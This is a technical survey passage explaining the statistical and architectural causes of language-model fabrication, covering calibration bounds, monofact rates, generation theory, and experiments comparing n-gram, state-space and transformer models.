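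The argument has a gap because $p$ is the source, while training measures the loss on a finite sample from it. A model with enough capacity can keep lowering its loss on the sample by memorising it, even as its loss on new text gets worse. The pressure towards calibration therefore applies to models that are trained to predict unseen text and are flexible enough to make the adjustment.

Measurements mostly agree with the theory. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and grouped answers by meaning instead of wording. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could destroy this calibration. So could letting a model reason in writing before it answered mathematical questions, which made base models underconfident. OpenAI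 had already found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and the post-trained version was less so. These tests only cover answers to questions, whereas Kalai and Vempala's measure covers everything a model might write, and they admit that it is impossible to compute for many models.

### The copier's escape

The bound also holds for a model that only copies an error-free training text. If the missing mass is 20%, the source assigns 20% of its probability to unseen statements and the copier assigns them none. The copier's miscalibration is therefore at least 20%, which cancels the monofact rate and brings the bound down to zero. The theorem rules out error-free models only when they are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example of an error-free model, a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies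 "I don't know" to any question they can't answer.

Das and Srivastava show that, under the same premises, a model that still writes new statements cannot avoid fabrication by giving up calibration in some less drastic way. They define the innovation rate as the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training text. If the model spreads this share over many statements, most of them are false, because true ones are rare. If it concentrates the share on a few, it has no basis for choosing them, and they are almost certainly false. Suppose there are a million unseen statements for every fact in the source. Then, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the new output is false, however the model distributes it. Miscalibration therefore reduces fabrication only to the extent that it stops the model from writing anything new. Das and Srivastava note that feedback on which outputs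 are true could change this by giving the model a basis for choosing.

Low loss, however, does not force a model to fabricate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves normally otherwise, so it fabricates less than 1% of the time. Its loss rises by at most $\log_2 100$, about 6.6 bits, per document, which is little for a long document. A model can therefore predict well and rarely fabricate, as long as it is badly calibrated, which weakens the popular summary that good predictors must hallucinate.

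### Validity against breadth

The copier makes no mistakes because it produces nothing new. Theorists have separately studied how much a generator must give up to avoid mistakes when its subject does follow rules. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced the setting in 2024. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string from the language that it has not been shown. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can do this for any countable collection, even when no algorithm could identify the adversary's language.

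It can do so by being cautious. Suppose the possible languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 4, of 8 and so on, and the examples so far are 8, 24 and 40. Further multiples of 8 are safe because they belong to every language that remains possible. But if the language is the even numbers, they cover only a quarter of it. In this collection, later examples would soon widen the guess. For some other collections, the original algorithm never covers more than a vanishing share of the language, as Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) explain in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) traces this to the algorithm repeatedly falling back on more restrictive sets.

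Whether validity requires sacrificing breadth depends on how one measures breadth. If one lists the strings in a fixed order and counts the share that the algorithm ever produces, an error-free algorithm can cover half of any language in a countable collection. Half is the most anyone can guarantee, because the algorithm is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples. Local coverage can be worse. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that in the worst case an error-free algorithm must neglect some stretches of the language. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that an algorithm that has to achieve its breadth on time must make some errors, though they can be rare.

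Panigrahi and colleagues let the algorithm keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. This helps with some uncountable collections, and for every rate above zero they construct a collection that needs at least that rate. They also show that error cannot always be traded for breadth, by constructing a collection for which no amount of error allows any breadth.

These results concern worst-case adversaries and infinite time, and they don't give a fabrication rate for an actual model. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) is closer to the statistical bounds because it works with probabilities. It shows that a generator must have learned the source's distribution if it makes few errors, has wide coverage and spreads its output evenly enough. Learning that distribution is hard for arbitrary facts because, according to Kalai and colleagues, a model would need "prohibitively large training data"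 to match the source exactly.

### Where the bound falls to zero

The inequality 572 < 120,523 may well be absent from a training text, but it follows from a rule that the text illustrates many times. A model that has learned the rule does not assign every unseen inequality the same probability of being true. The lower bound's central premise therefore fails, and the bound does not apply. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

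We can apply the bound separately to each kind of fact. If the text repeats nearly all arbitrary facts of a certain kind, the monofact rate for that kind is close to zero, and so is the bound. In a hypothetical example from Kalai and Vempala, half of all posts about lunches contain a fact found nowhere else, so a calibrated model would fabricate about half of the lunches it describes. References to books and articles usually appear more than once, because authors and institutions list them on CVs, websites and indexes. Their missing mass should therefore be small, yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications. They must have another cause, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity.

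It is less clear how the monofact rate changes as training texts grow. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant share of entities appears exactly once, however large the collection. But the monofact rate is a share of statements rather than of entities, such as the people in the birthday example, two thirds of whom appear once. It can therefore fall steadily even if every new batch of text adds new names.

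A model can also make errors when the bound is zero. The classification inequality holds whatever the cause of the model's mistakes, and a missing fact is only one possible cause. A type of model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will make errors even on facts that its training text repeats a thousand times. For example, a trigram model cannot reliably match a pronoun to a name five words back.

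## What n-gram, recurrent and transformer models can represent

A trigram model's failure to match a distant pronoun is an example of what Kalai and colleagues call a poor-model error. They distinguish two forms. In one, no model in the family can do the task, just as no straight line can separate the inside of a circle from the outside. In the other, some model in the family can do the task, but training did not find it.

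They measure the first form by the error of the best classifier in the family:

$$\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr[g(x) \neq f(x)]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the correct label, valid or invalid, for an answer $x$. The family $\mathcal{G}$ contains every classifier that combines a model of the given type with a probability threshold. If $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is 0.3, even the best of these classifiers mislabels 30% of the test answers. A model's error rate when generating text is linked to its error rate as a classifier, so a high $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ also means errors in the generated text.

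### Her mind or his mind

Kalai and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right continuation is "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second, and each is wrong for the other prompt.

Both prompts end in "out of", and these are the only words a trigram model uses from them. It therefore gives "her mind" the same probability $a$ after either prompt, and likewise "his mind" the same probability $b$, with $a+b \le 1$. The model is right with probability $a$ after the first prompt and $b$ after the second, which averages to $(a+b)/2$, or at most one half. Every trigram model therefore errs at least half the time on this pair, whether it always writes "her mind" or chooses between the two completions at random.

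The classification argument leads to the same result. The test has four combinations of prompt and continuation, each with a weight of one quarter. A trigram classifier must label "her mind" the same way after both prompts, and "his mind" the same way after both, so it mislabels one of the two combinations for each continuation. Half the labels are wrong at any threshold, so $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G}) = 1/2$.

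The general inequality between writing and classifying is no use here, because each prompt has as many wrong answers as right ones and the correction term cancels the whole bound. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for questions with $C$ options, exactly one of them right:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

With two options and $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G}) = 1/2$, the bound is again one half. It has no calibration term, so a trigram model cannot lower its error rate here by being miscalibrated. But the value of one half depends on the mix of prompts. If nine prompts in ten began with "She", a model that always wrote "her mind" would err 10% of the time.

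### Nine words and too few counts

The pronoun is the eighth word before "her", so an n-gram model needs n = 9 to include it in the context. A 9-gram model can complete both sentences correctly, but training needs counts for both eight-word contexts to find such a model. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $4 \times 10^{37}$ contexts of that length. Most of them are nonsense, but Kalai and colleagues note that the data an n-gram model needs still grows exponentially with n.

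The counts also don't carry over from one wording to another. If a text contains "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" a thousand times, a 9-gram model still has no count for "She lost it and was utterly out of".

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) took documents from many sources and, at each token, looked for the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurred in a training text of 360 billion tokens. They had first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. For at least half of the tokens, the longest match was six tokens or fewer. A 9-gram model trained on that text would therefore have had no count for its full eight-token context at least half the time.

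### How smoothing creates new combinations

The simplest form of smoothing moves probability to unseen word sequences by adding a small number $\lambda$ to every count:

$$\hat{p}(w \mid h) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(h\,w) + \lambda}{\mathrm{count}(h) + \lambda D}$$

where $h$ is the context, $w$ the next word and $D$ the size of the vocabulary. The two sentences "Ana was born in Lima" and "Ben was born in Oslo" contain seven different words. Without smoothing, the 5-gram model trained on them never made an error. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it completes "Ana was born in" with Lima 65% of the time and with each of the other six words about 6% of the time. One of those words is Oslo, which gives a fabrication. The other five give nonsense such as "Ana was born in was".

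Backoff spreads the moved probability more sensibly by using a shorter context. Suppose the program lowers the count of Lima after "Ana was born in" from 1 to 0.9. It gives the remaining 0.1 to words that never followed this context, in proportion to how often they followed "was born in". Oslo is the only such word, so it receives all of the 0.1. The model now never writes nonsense, but one time in ten it writes the fabrication "Ana was born in Oslo".

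Smoothing also lets a model write true sentences that are not in its training text. N-gram systems need it because, without it, one unseen combination gives a good sentence a probability of zero. But the counts record only that "Oslo" often follows "was born in", which is equally good evidence for a true new sentence and a false one.

### Infini-gram

Liu and colleagues built Infini-gram to give an n-gram model as much context as the data allows. They indexed 5 trillion tokens of text and set no limit on n. A table of counts would be impossible at that scale, since a table of 5-grams alone takes 28 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. They instead use a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and last. Counting a phrase in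 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

To predict the next token, the program finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the training text and estimates probabilities from the counts of the tokens that followed it. In tests with the 360-billion-token text, Liu and colleagues scored a prediction as correct if the actual next token had a probability above one half. The model with no limit on match length was right for 47% of tokens, and a 5-gram model for 29%. The unlimited model's accuracy rose above 75% where at least 15 preceding tokens matched the training text.

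The model is good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names that have already begun. After "educated at Tr", it correctly adds "inity College". It is much worse at recalling facts, such as choosing the first token of a name. Liu and colleagues attribute this to too little context. The nearby letters are enough to complete "Trinity", but choosing Trinity over another college depends on who the sentence is about, and that person's name may lie outside the matched text.

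When no long match exists, the program uses a shorter one, which can lead it to assign a high probability to a fabrication. Suppose the only sentence about a retired dentist in the training text is "Ana, a retired dentist, was born in Lima". Given "Cara, a retired dentist, was born in", the program matches everything after the name, finds a single continuation and predicts Lima with a probability of 1.

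In Liu and colleagues' test, the training text showed only one possible continuation for more than half of the tokens. The model was certain of that continuation, but it was wrong in 25% of these cases. A wrong next token does not necessarily make a statement false, but a model that is certain and wrong this often is badly calibrated.

Infini-gram still helps neural models predict text. Mixing its probabilities with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 closed up to 19% of the gap to perfect prediction, on a standard measure of how well a model predicts held-out text. In preliminary trials of text generation, however, the mixture didn't help and could do harm, because the n-gram part sometimes supplied an irrelevant token that made the text digress.

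### Transformers that act as n-gram models

A transformer can do everything an n-gram model can. The proof by Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, gives explicit constructions. A transformer layer can run several attention calculations side by side, each called a head. For a 4-gram model, one layer with three heads is enough:

1. The first head attends only to the current word, the second only to the word before it, and the third only to the word before that.
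2. The layer joins the three results into one long vector, in which a single entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The position of the 1 identifies the three-word context.
3. The output step uses that position to look up a row in a table of next-word probabilities, which are exactly those of the 4-gram model.

A transformer can represent any n-gram model in the same way with n−1 heads, or it can use n−1 layers with one head each to pass the words along one position at a time. A transformer with eight heads can therefore copy a 9-gram model that completes both pronoun sentences correctly, so the trigram bound does not apply to it. Recurrent networks can also represent n-gram models, and Svete and Cotterell note that they do so particularly efficiently.

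The constructions use forms of attention that can give a word exactly zero weight. Ordinary transformers use softmax, which gives every word some weight, and Svete and Cotterell only conjecture that a close approximation is possible with it. The lookup vector also needs one entry for every possible context, so the construction is as large as the n-gram table it copies. The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not whether training would find it.

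Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested that second point in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*. They generated random n-gram models over small sets of symbols, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and measured how far a trained model's probabilities were from the true ones. In some of the random models, the probabilities after each context were arbitrary. In others, a shared set of parameters produced the probabilities, so similar contexts had similar continuations. The table gives this gap for the best version of each method; lower is better.

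| Model to learn | Counting methods | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, n = 6, 8 symbols | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary, n = 6, 16 symbols | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| Shared, n = 6, 16 symbols | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Shared, n = 12, 256 symbols | 89.9 | 34.0 |

Counting predicts much better than the transformer when each context has its own arbitrary probabilities and there are few enough contexts for them to recur. With 8 symbols, there are about 33,000 five-symbol contexts. With 16, there are about a million, and both methods do badly. The transformer predicts better when there are too many contexts for counting to work but they follow a common pattern.

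This resembles the difference between arbitrary and systematic facts. What a transformer learns about one context affects its predictions for similar ones, which helps when the contexts are related. When they are unrelated, as with the birthdays of two people with similar names, this may cause errors that a table of counts would avoid. The resemblance is loose, because these experiments used random symbols and measured probabilities over whole strings, not the truth of statements.

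### How much of a transformer's output n-gram rules describe

Real text has both patterns and exceptions, and *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* examines how closely a transformer trained on such text follows n-gram statistics. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on simple children's stories and compared its predictions with those of rules based on counts from the same stories. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and it can match each token exactly, drop it or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those three words in the stories, while another counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog".

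There are 378 such rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The rule and the transformer had the same top choice 78% of the time, or 79% with another measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

These numbers overstate how similar the transformer is to n-gram rules, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match. Ordinary backoff, a single rule fixed in advance, agreed with the transformer on the children's stories 56.7% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because they can't be used to predict which rule will fit next. He also thinks the best language models clearly go well beyond such rules.

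The rules matched the model's predictions most closely where separate training runs gave similar predictions, including in some rare contexts. During training, the model's predictions first came close to those of the simplest rules, then moved towards those of rules that use more context. Rules that accept any word in some positions show how a transformer can make predictions without an exact match. A rule that requires "Ana" and "born in" but ignores the words between them can link Ana to Lima in a sentence that is not in the training text. A rule that ignores the name makes the same mistake as the n-gram model.

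### A memory of fixed size

State-space models, such as Mamba, are a newer design that shares the recurrent network's state of fixed size. They update it with a simpler formula,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ represents the current token and the grids of numbers $A_t$ and $B_t$ may depend on it. Their advantage over transformers is that the memory they need does not grow with the length of the text.

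Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove what this costs in the simplest possible task, repeating the prompt. Take a prompt of $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, so that $D^L$ prompts are equally likely. Once the model has read the prompt, everything it writes depends on its state. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, the model can produce at most $|S|$ different copies, so

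$$\mathrm{err} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A model whose state is ten bits too small to hold the prompt copies it correctly less than once in a thousand attempts. The argument also applies to n-gram models, because their state is the last n−1 words.

The states used in practice are fairly large. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of one thousand 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The bound therefore matters only for long prompts that the model cannot compress.

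A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so its memory grows with the prompt. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies its prompt by taking the last few tokens it has written, finding the same sequence in the prompt and writing the token that follows it. This is the Infini-gram method applied to the prompt instead of the training text. It fails only if the prompt contains the same sequence twice. In a prompt of 300 random letters, the chance that any five-letter sequence repeats is below 1%. A transformer they trained seems to have learned this method, since its accuracy fell when they planted repeated sequences of five or more tokens.

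To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, did not learn the task at all, although the one tested was much smaller. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba and the LSTM failed on strings only slightly longer, while transformers lost accuracy gradually as length increased.

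### Phone books and paragraphs

Copying random letters is an artificial task, but looking up a fact in a long prompt requires similar abilities. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, on such tasks. The models were similar in size, from about 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens, so the main difference between them was architecture. Mamba was slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

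Each prompt in the first test contained a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model did better than the largest Mamba, which had nearly seven times as many parameters. In the second test, the 2.8-billion-parameter models answered questions about a paragraph. They scored about the same on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs grew longer. The second result is less certain because the test used only 50 questions.

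State size alone does not explain the phone book result. The digits of seventy ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, and a state of one thousand 32-bit numbers holds 32,000. Jelassi and colleagues also found that large Mamba models failed to copy text that would have fit in their state. The phone book result therefore looks more like Kalai and colleagues' second form of error, in which a suitable model exists but training does not find it.

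The order of the prompt also matters. In a smaller experiment with random tokens, the model had to find a given sequence and output what followed it. Transformers did much better when the sequence to look for came after the text. When it came first, Mamba and the LSTM could check for it as they processed the text and ignore the rest, and they succeeded even on strings much longer than those in training. Recurrent models do better on some tasks. Jelassi and colleagues cite work in which LSTMs easily kept track of one changing value over a long sequence, while transformers made errors on unfamiliar sequences.

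All these tests concern facts in the prompt. A model has to store a birthday it saw in training in its parameters, and the copying bound does not apply to those. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect Mamba to fabricate more birthdays than a transformer. The phone book scores show only how often a model gave the right number, so they do not separate plausible wrong numbers from other failures.

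Jelassi and colleagues suggest combining the two designs, so that a state-space model can use attention to look back at its input. Jamba is one such hybrid. *Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jamba multiplied four-digit by three-digit numbers correctly 17% of the time, compared with about 27% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, and they differed in training data and size, so the difference is weak evidence about the architecture.

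### Putting two facts together

Attention is good at finding a single fact in a prompt, but some questions require combining two. For example, to answer when Frédéric Chopin's father was born, a model may have to combine two statements in the prompt, that his father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses this example and proves that a single attention layer cannot answer such questions reliably if the prompt lists enough people.

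Their proof splits the prompt among three imaginary people. Grace has the sentences about fathers, Faye has the sentences about birthdays, and Xavier has to answer the question. All three know the question is about Frédéric, but only Grace knows who his father is. She and Faye cannot talk to each other, so Faye must send Xavier information about birthdays without knowing which one he needs.

Attention severely limits what Faye can send. The output of a head is a weighted average, and her sentences contribute to it through one sum of $d$ numbers and one total weight. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, her whole message is $H(d+1)p$ bits long. Peng and colleagues let each of $n$ people have any of $n$ possible values, so a complete list takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If the message is shorter than that, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is correct.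 With $R$ bits missing, the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over all lists and questions, is at least

$$\frac{R}{3\,n \log_2 n}$$

For a layer with 12 heads, $d = 64$ and $p = 16$, the message is 12,480 bits. A list of 1,000 people takes about 10,000 bits, which fits in the message, so the theorem does not guarantee any errors. For 10,000 people, the list takes about 133,000 bits and the layer errs at least 30% of the time. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate never exceeds one third.

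Zubić and colleagues adapted the proof to show that a single state-space layer has the same problem. The effect of all Faye's sentences on the layer's state reduces to one grid of $d \times d$ numbers and one list of $d$ numbers, so her message has $(d^2 + d)p$ bits. If this is less than half of $n \log_2 n$, the layer errs at least one time in six.

Deployed models have dozens of layers, so they might avoid the limitation the theorem describes. An early layer could copy the name "Nicolas Chopin" to the position of the question, and a later one could then look up his birthday. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper transformers share the weakness, but they offer only anecdotal evidence. Zubić and colleagues make a similar conjecture about state-space models.

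Peng and colleagues proved a separate theorem that applies to transformers with any number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, these models cannot perform several basic computations needed for long chains of reasoning when the inputs are large enough.

A model can also solve the problem by writing out intermediate steps. Once it has written that Frédéric's father was Nicolas Chopin, the second step is an ordinary lookup. Peng and colleagues agree that a short written step can plausibly overcome their limit on combining two facts, though a single layer needs far more written text for long chains.

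### Letters inside tokens

Written steps also help with counting letters, which is difficult because of how the model receives the word. Kalai and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-V3 and similar models receive DEEPSEEK as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. Each token is represented by a list of numbers that does not directly show its spelling. To count the Ds, the model must have learned in training that EEP and SEE contain none.

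When DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out, each letter becomes a separate item in its context, which removes the difficulty. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's wrong answers came from a poor model rather than a missing fact. They think such questions may also be unlike most of the training text, but consider this a less likely cause because R1 answers them reliably.

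## The same test on n-gram models and transformers

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound depends on the monofact rate and calibration, and has no term for the type of model. One can therefore test it by fixing a list of true facts, varying how often each appears in the training text, and counting the false statements that different models produce. Miao and Kearns did this in a 2025 paper, with a journal version in February 2026. They used bigram models, which choose each word from the previous word alone, and four already trained transformers, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on a small set of facts.

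The first version of the paper thanks Kalai for helpful discussions, so replications by other groups are a useful independent check.

### Film facts and bigram models

The n-gram experiment used facts from IMDb, an online film database. Each fact had six parts, so a bigram model given the first part could complete the statement in five steps. Miao and Kearns counted as a fabrication any generated statement that was not on their list of true facts. This made the scoring exact, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

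They controlled repetition by drawing the frequency of each fact from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The probability that a fact's frequency $X$ exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the lowest frequency and $\gamma$ is the shape parameter. With $\gamma = 1$, one fact in ten is more than ten times as frequent as the rarest. With $\gamma = 4$, only one in ten thousand is. A low $\gamma$ therefore gives a training text in which a few facts recur constantly and the monofact rate is low.

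With 10,000 samples, fabrication rose from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%. In the first version, fabrication also rose in a roughly straight line, from about 0% to 45% as the monofact rate rose to 80%. A Zipf distribution, which also has a few very common items, gave similar results.

Bell-shaped (Gaussian) frequencies only produced monofact rates between 70% and 90%, and within that range the link with fabrication was much weaker. Miao and Kearns explain that most facts then have similar frequencies, so no word pairs dominate. A trend is hard to see across only 20 percentage points, so this is weak evidence against the theorem, but it suggests that uneven repetition itself matters.

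At the top of the range, the fabrication rate of 50% is far below the monofact rate of 100%. Under the bound, this is possible only if the model is badly calibrated. For 10,000 samples, the sampling term is 0.07, so miscalibration must be at least about 43% if false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. Half of the output is true, and nearly all of that half must be copied from the training text, since a chance recombination of six parts is rarely true. But a monofact rate near 100% means the source gives almost all its probability to facts the training text lacks. A bigram model can match its training counts word by word and still be badly calibrated over whole facts.

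Miao and Kearns also measured miscalibration differently from the theorem. They sorted statements into bins and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose the source gives two bins 80% and 20%, and the model gives them 90% and 10%. The theorem's measure is 0.1, while the KL divergence from source to model is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044$$

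For larger gaps, the KL divergence can exceed 1, unlike the theorem's measure. Miao and Kearns therefore call their version an empirical analogue of the bound. They say its coefficients vary with the model's class and capacity, whereas in the theorem the monofact rate and the miscalibration both have a coefficient of 1 for every model. Their results support the predicted direction of the effect more strongly than the predicted size.

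### Three invented films

The rising line could also have a cause other than missing facts. Suppose the training text contains three invented films, each with a title, a genre and a year:

- Harbour, drama, 1961
- Orchard, drama, 1987
- Signal, comedy, 1999

A bigram model without smoothing picks a title with probability proportional to its count, then the genre, then the year. Once it has written "drama", the title is no longer in its context, so it can give Harbour Orchard's year. A trigram model still has the title in its context and does not make this error. The table shows the share of false statements for different numbers of copies.

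| Copies of Harbour, Orchard, Signal | Monofact rate | Bigram fabrication | Trigram fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 8, 1, 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 28, 1, 1 | 7% | 6% | 0% |

Copying every film ten times lowers the monofact rate from 100% to zero but doesn't change the bigram model's output. Copying one film more than the others reduces fabrication, because the model then usually starts with Harbour and usually follows "drama" with Harbour's year. In the last two rows, fabrication falls along with the monofact rate, as it did in the experiment. But every error in the table is about a film that the training text describes correctly.

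Pareto-distributed repetition resembles the last two rows. The first version of the paper gives much the same explanation, that frequent facts strengthen their own word pairs and the model memorises those transitions. This is consistent with the theorem, because the proof counts "Harbour, drama, 1987" as an unseen statement. But the theorem is interesting because it predicts errors that no better model could avoid, and a trigram model avoids all of the errors here.

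A fabrication rate of 50% for film facts reflects the number of parts in each fact as well as how many facts the training text lacks. Suppose a bigram model stays with the fact it began 87% of the time at each step. It would complete a six-part fact correctly about half the time, since that takes five steps and $0.87^5 \approx 0.50$. It would complete a three-part fact, which takes two steps, correctly 76% of the time.

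### Longer contexts mean more copying

Miao and Kearns say that higher-order (longer-context) n-gram models fabricate less. The three films show why one would expect this. When each fact has six parts, a model with n = 6 and no smoothing or backoff can only reproduce its training text, like the five-word model trained on Ana and Ben.

A bigram model has a high innovation rate, in Das and Srivastava's sense, because it recombines word pairs from different facts. A longer context lowers the rate without adding any knowledge about films.

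The theorem's bound still holds, because the model gets closer to the badly calibrated copier as the context gets longer. Comparing n-gram orders therefore gives only weak evidence about which model would answer questions better.

### Four fine-tuned transformers

In the second half of the study, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large on 10,000 synthetic biographies. They varied the repetition in the training data to give monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again reported that fabrication rises with the monofact rate. T5 and GPT-2 are both transformers, but T5 has an encoder that reads an input and a decoder that writes the output, while GPT-2 only continues a text. T5-small has about 60 million parameters, and the two "large" models have about 770 million each.

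Although the tests have the same outline, the bigram models learned from rows of real film data and the transformers from invented biographies, so a difference in their fabrication rates could come from the facts, the format or the architecture. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training a bigram model on the biographies or a transformer on the film facts.

The models also differ in prior training. A bigram model starts with an empty table, so without smoothing it can produce only words from its training text. T5 and GPT-2 had already been trained on a large amount of web text, which could not have included the invented people but did include thousands of real towns, employers and dates. They can therefore produce plausible details that appear in none of the biographies, which gives them more ways to be wrong. Prior training may also make the format easier for them to learn.

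Prior training can have a large effect. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught two copies of GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. One copy was pretrained as usual, and the other started from random parameters. They trained both with differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that no single training example has much influence. At the lowest noise level, the pretrained copy needed far fewer repetitions to learn a fact. They used only five facts for each level of repetition, but the gap was clear. An ideal comparison with a bigram model would therefore start the transformer from random parameters.

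Fabrication rose with the monofact rate both in a simple table of counts and in neural networks with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. The two parts together do not show whether a transformer fabricates more or less than a bigram model would on the same facts.

### Repeating some facts on purpose

The theorem allows a badly calibrated model to fabricate less. Miao and Kearns tried to exploit this with a method they call selective upweighting, which repeats a few training examples so that the model becomes overconfident about them. The repeats add no new facts, and their analysis uses the monofact rate of the original text, so any change in fabrication should come from miscalibration.

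In the first version, they trained bigram models on 5,000 statements and duplicated a growing number of the statements, starting with 312. Fabrication fell, by up to 50% where the monofact rate was high. Miscalibration jumped after the first 312 duplicates and stayed high until the number of duplicates approached 5,000. It then returned to its starting level, because doubling every count leaves every probability unchanged.

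The three films show what a bigram model gains and loses. Suppose each film appears once, and Harbour is then repeated until it appears ten times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output that is false | 33% | 15% |
| Output that is the true sentence about Harbour | 17% | 76% |
| Wrong year when asked about Harbour | 50% | 9% |
| Wrong year when asked about Orchard | 50% | 91% |
| Average error over the three films | 33% | 33% |

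Fabrication in free generation falls by more than half, mostly because the model repeats one true sentence. With one direct question about each film, the average error doesn't change, since the error on Orchard rises as much as the error on Harbour falls. Real film facts overlap in more complicated ways, so the two changes may not cancel exactly. Still, a lower fabrication rate in free generation is poor evidence that a bigram model has become more reliable for someone who chooses the questions.

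In the transformer T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times cut fabrication by roughly 40%, and Miao and Kearns report that accuracy did not change. Ordinary further training gradually improved accuracy but left fabrication high.

Some answers must be neither accurate nor fabricated, because otherwise one measure could not change while the other stayed the same. These answers may include true biographies of the wrong person. Such a biography is on the list of true facts, so it is not a fabrication by the study's definition, but it is useless to someone who asked about another person. If repetition mainly replaced invented biographies with true but irrelevant ones, fabrication would fall while accuracy stayed the same. Testing this explanation would require knowing how often the repeated biographies appeared in answers about other people.

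The 5% figure also makes the intervention sound smaller than it is. Five per cent of 10,000 examples is 500, and ten copies of each make 5,000. If these copies are mixed with the other 9,500 examples, repeated biographies make up about a third of the text.

### When to repeat

Late in training, repetition reduced fabrication in the T5 models but increased it in the GPT-2 models. Early in training, repetition reduced fabrication in the GPT-2 models by 8 to 10%.

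Size cannot explain this, because T5-large and GPT2-large have almost the same number of parameters. Architecture might explain it, since T5 is an encoder–decoder model and GPT-2 is decoder-only. But the two families were also pretrained on different text and different tasks. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, while GPT-2 learned to predict the next token. Two families are too few to tell which of these differences is responsible.

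The first version suggested adding controlled duplicates during post-training to offset the usual removal of duplicates. But post-training comes late, and today's chatbots mostly share the decoder-only design of GPT-2, where late repetition backfired. That result is a serious problem for the suggestion, though much larger models may behave differently.

Timing also cannot matter for a bigram model, which ends up with the same counts whatever order it reads the text in. A network's parameters do depend on the order, because each example adjusts parameters that earlier examples have already changed.

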